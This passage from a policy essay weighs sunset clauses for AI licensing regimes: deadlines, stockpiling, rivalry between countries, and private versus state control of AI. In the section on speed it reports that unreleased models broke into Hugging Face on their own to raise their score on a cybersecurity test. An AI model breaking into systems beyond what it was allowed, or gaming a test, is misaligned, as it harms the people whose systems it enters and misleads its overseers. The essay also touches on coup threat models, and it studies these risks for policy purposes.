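Someone who thinks that ending too soon could cause human extinction might put the harm at 1,000 units or far more. At 1,000, the harm from default termination is about 33 even with a guaranteed vote, so default continuation is better again. But a permanent authority could also become a lasting dictatorship. If that possibility raised the harm of permanent limits to 1,000 as well, the harm from default continuation would be about 350. The choice depends on how bad the two disasters are relative to each other and how likely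 each default is to cause one, so a large estimate for only one disaster can't settle it.

The example makes both defaults look better than they might be, because it assumes that the uncertainty ends after two years. If the danger were still unclear then, default termination would create a new risk of failure at every deadline, and default continuation would let officials keep citing the uncertainty as a reason to keep the powers. Growing danger therefore weakens the case for a plain sunset clause more than anything else discussed here. It is a weaker objection to a clause that guarantees a vote and keeps permanent safety rules in place after the special powers end.

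### Deadlines and the speed of AI

The invented licensing power has a first term of three years, which is short for a statute, but AI can change a lot in that time. Amodei notes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to act on a single issue, and he worries that recent policies are already at least a year behind.

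Even people inside the companies find the pace hard to manage. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and Pachocki published his essay three days later (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer.

AI is also more advanced than public releases show. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to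 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were acting on their own to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

Some employees think companies should keep their future frontier models for internal use. Releases could then slow while AI kept improving, and a parliament that judged the danger by public products would badly underestimate it. A reviewer therefore needs access to internal models from the time developers train them.

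Even a thorough report could be out of date by the deadline. The invented law leaves six months between the Review Office's report and the end of a licensing term. At the rates of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7 in that time. The office should therefore publish an update shortly before the vote. Parliament could also let the office call an early vote after a sudden advance.

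A fixed end date also lets developers prepare, and Finke expects those who are confident a limit will expire to use the remaining time to get ready for a larger effort. A cap on training does not stop a company from buying chips, and the fastest current plan for building a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months. A company could begin building a year before the deadline and start a very large training run the day after it.

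This would reduce the protection from the invented law's permanent rules. With the company in the earlier example, which has 50,000 H100s, parliament would have about four months to restore licensing. If the company had expanded to 500,000 chips while it waited, training would take a week after the 60-day notice period, and parliament would have just over two months.

Governments could limit preparation as well as training, but Finke notes that this would make an agreement harder to enforce. Limiting preparation would also widen the regime's powers just as they were supposed to end. A gradual ending seems better. After a failed renewal, the cap could triple every six months for two years and then disappear. A company would gain less from being ready on the first day, and parliament could see how each new group of models behaved. The schedule would need a firm final date, or it would become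 another savings clause.

The start of a regime can cause the same kind of rush. Barnett warns that governments expecting a global ban may stockpile chips beforehand to keep some AI capability outside the monitoring system. Announcing a starting date years ahead would give them time to do it.

Competition between countries adds to the pressure to lift AI restrictions. A country doesn't fall behind others when it stops holding suspects for 28 days, but one that restricts AI while others don't may soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A three-year national regime would last six times as long, so legislators would hear well before the deadline that foreign companies were overtaking their own, whether or not AI had become any safer.

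Competition between countries gives lawmakers a reason to end limits on private companies early, because those limits hold the country back, but to renew a national project, because the project is how the country competes. Lawmakers who fear a permanent authority should therefore worry more about a national project than about a cap on training. Under a treaty, the effect of competition would also depend on which governments had a veto.

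A treaty could relieve the pressure if countries trusted one another to comply. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, who said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI together, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

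Speed, stockpiling and competition are mostly reasons to design a sunset clause differently, with shorter terms, up-to-date reviews and a gradual ending. They also weaken the case for having a temporary regime at all, but only when a country faces strong rivals and has no agreement with them.

### The same dangers in private hands

Leaving AI to private companies avoids few of these problems. A company's executives could also use AI to replace people who might refuse an order, and Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI projects among those who might attempt a coup. Amodei, who leads an AI company, worries that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies. If companies kept their strongest models internal, only a few people could use them, and nobody would vote on whether that should continue.

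Companies do have some checks of their own. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its model training. But employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and companies can change voluntary rules much more easily than legislatures can change laws.

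The results of private development are just as permanent, and there could be more copies to control because several companies may train similar models. Legislators also face the same speed when private companies develop AI. The danger of ending limits too soon applies even more directly to a country without limits, which is already taking the risk that others fear at the deadline. Only the rush to prepare for an end date is specific to a temporary regime.

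An important advantage of private development is that it divides power. Several companies compete, none commands an army, and a government can regulate or prosecute any of them. But competition also pushes them all to move faster. Barnett and Scher rate a lightly regulated private industry high for the risk that terrorists or other malicious people misuse AI, and medium for the risk of war between great powers. They rate an American national project low for misuse but high for war, and an international halt low for both. On these ratings, a government that replaced private companies with its own project would reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of war.

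A government that ignored a sunset clause would also be harder to stop than a company that broke the law, because the police who enforce court orders answer to the government. Temporary control of AI is therefore safer when officials restrain the companies with the most capable models than when officials have those models themselves.
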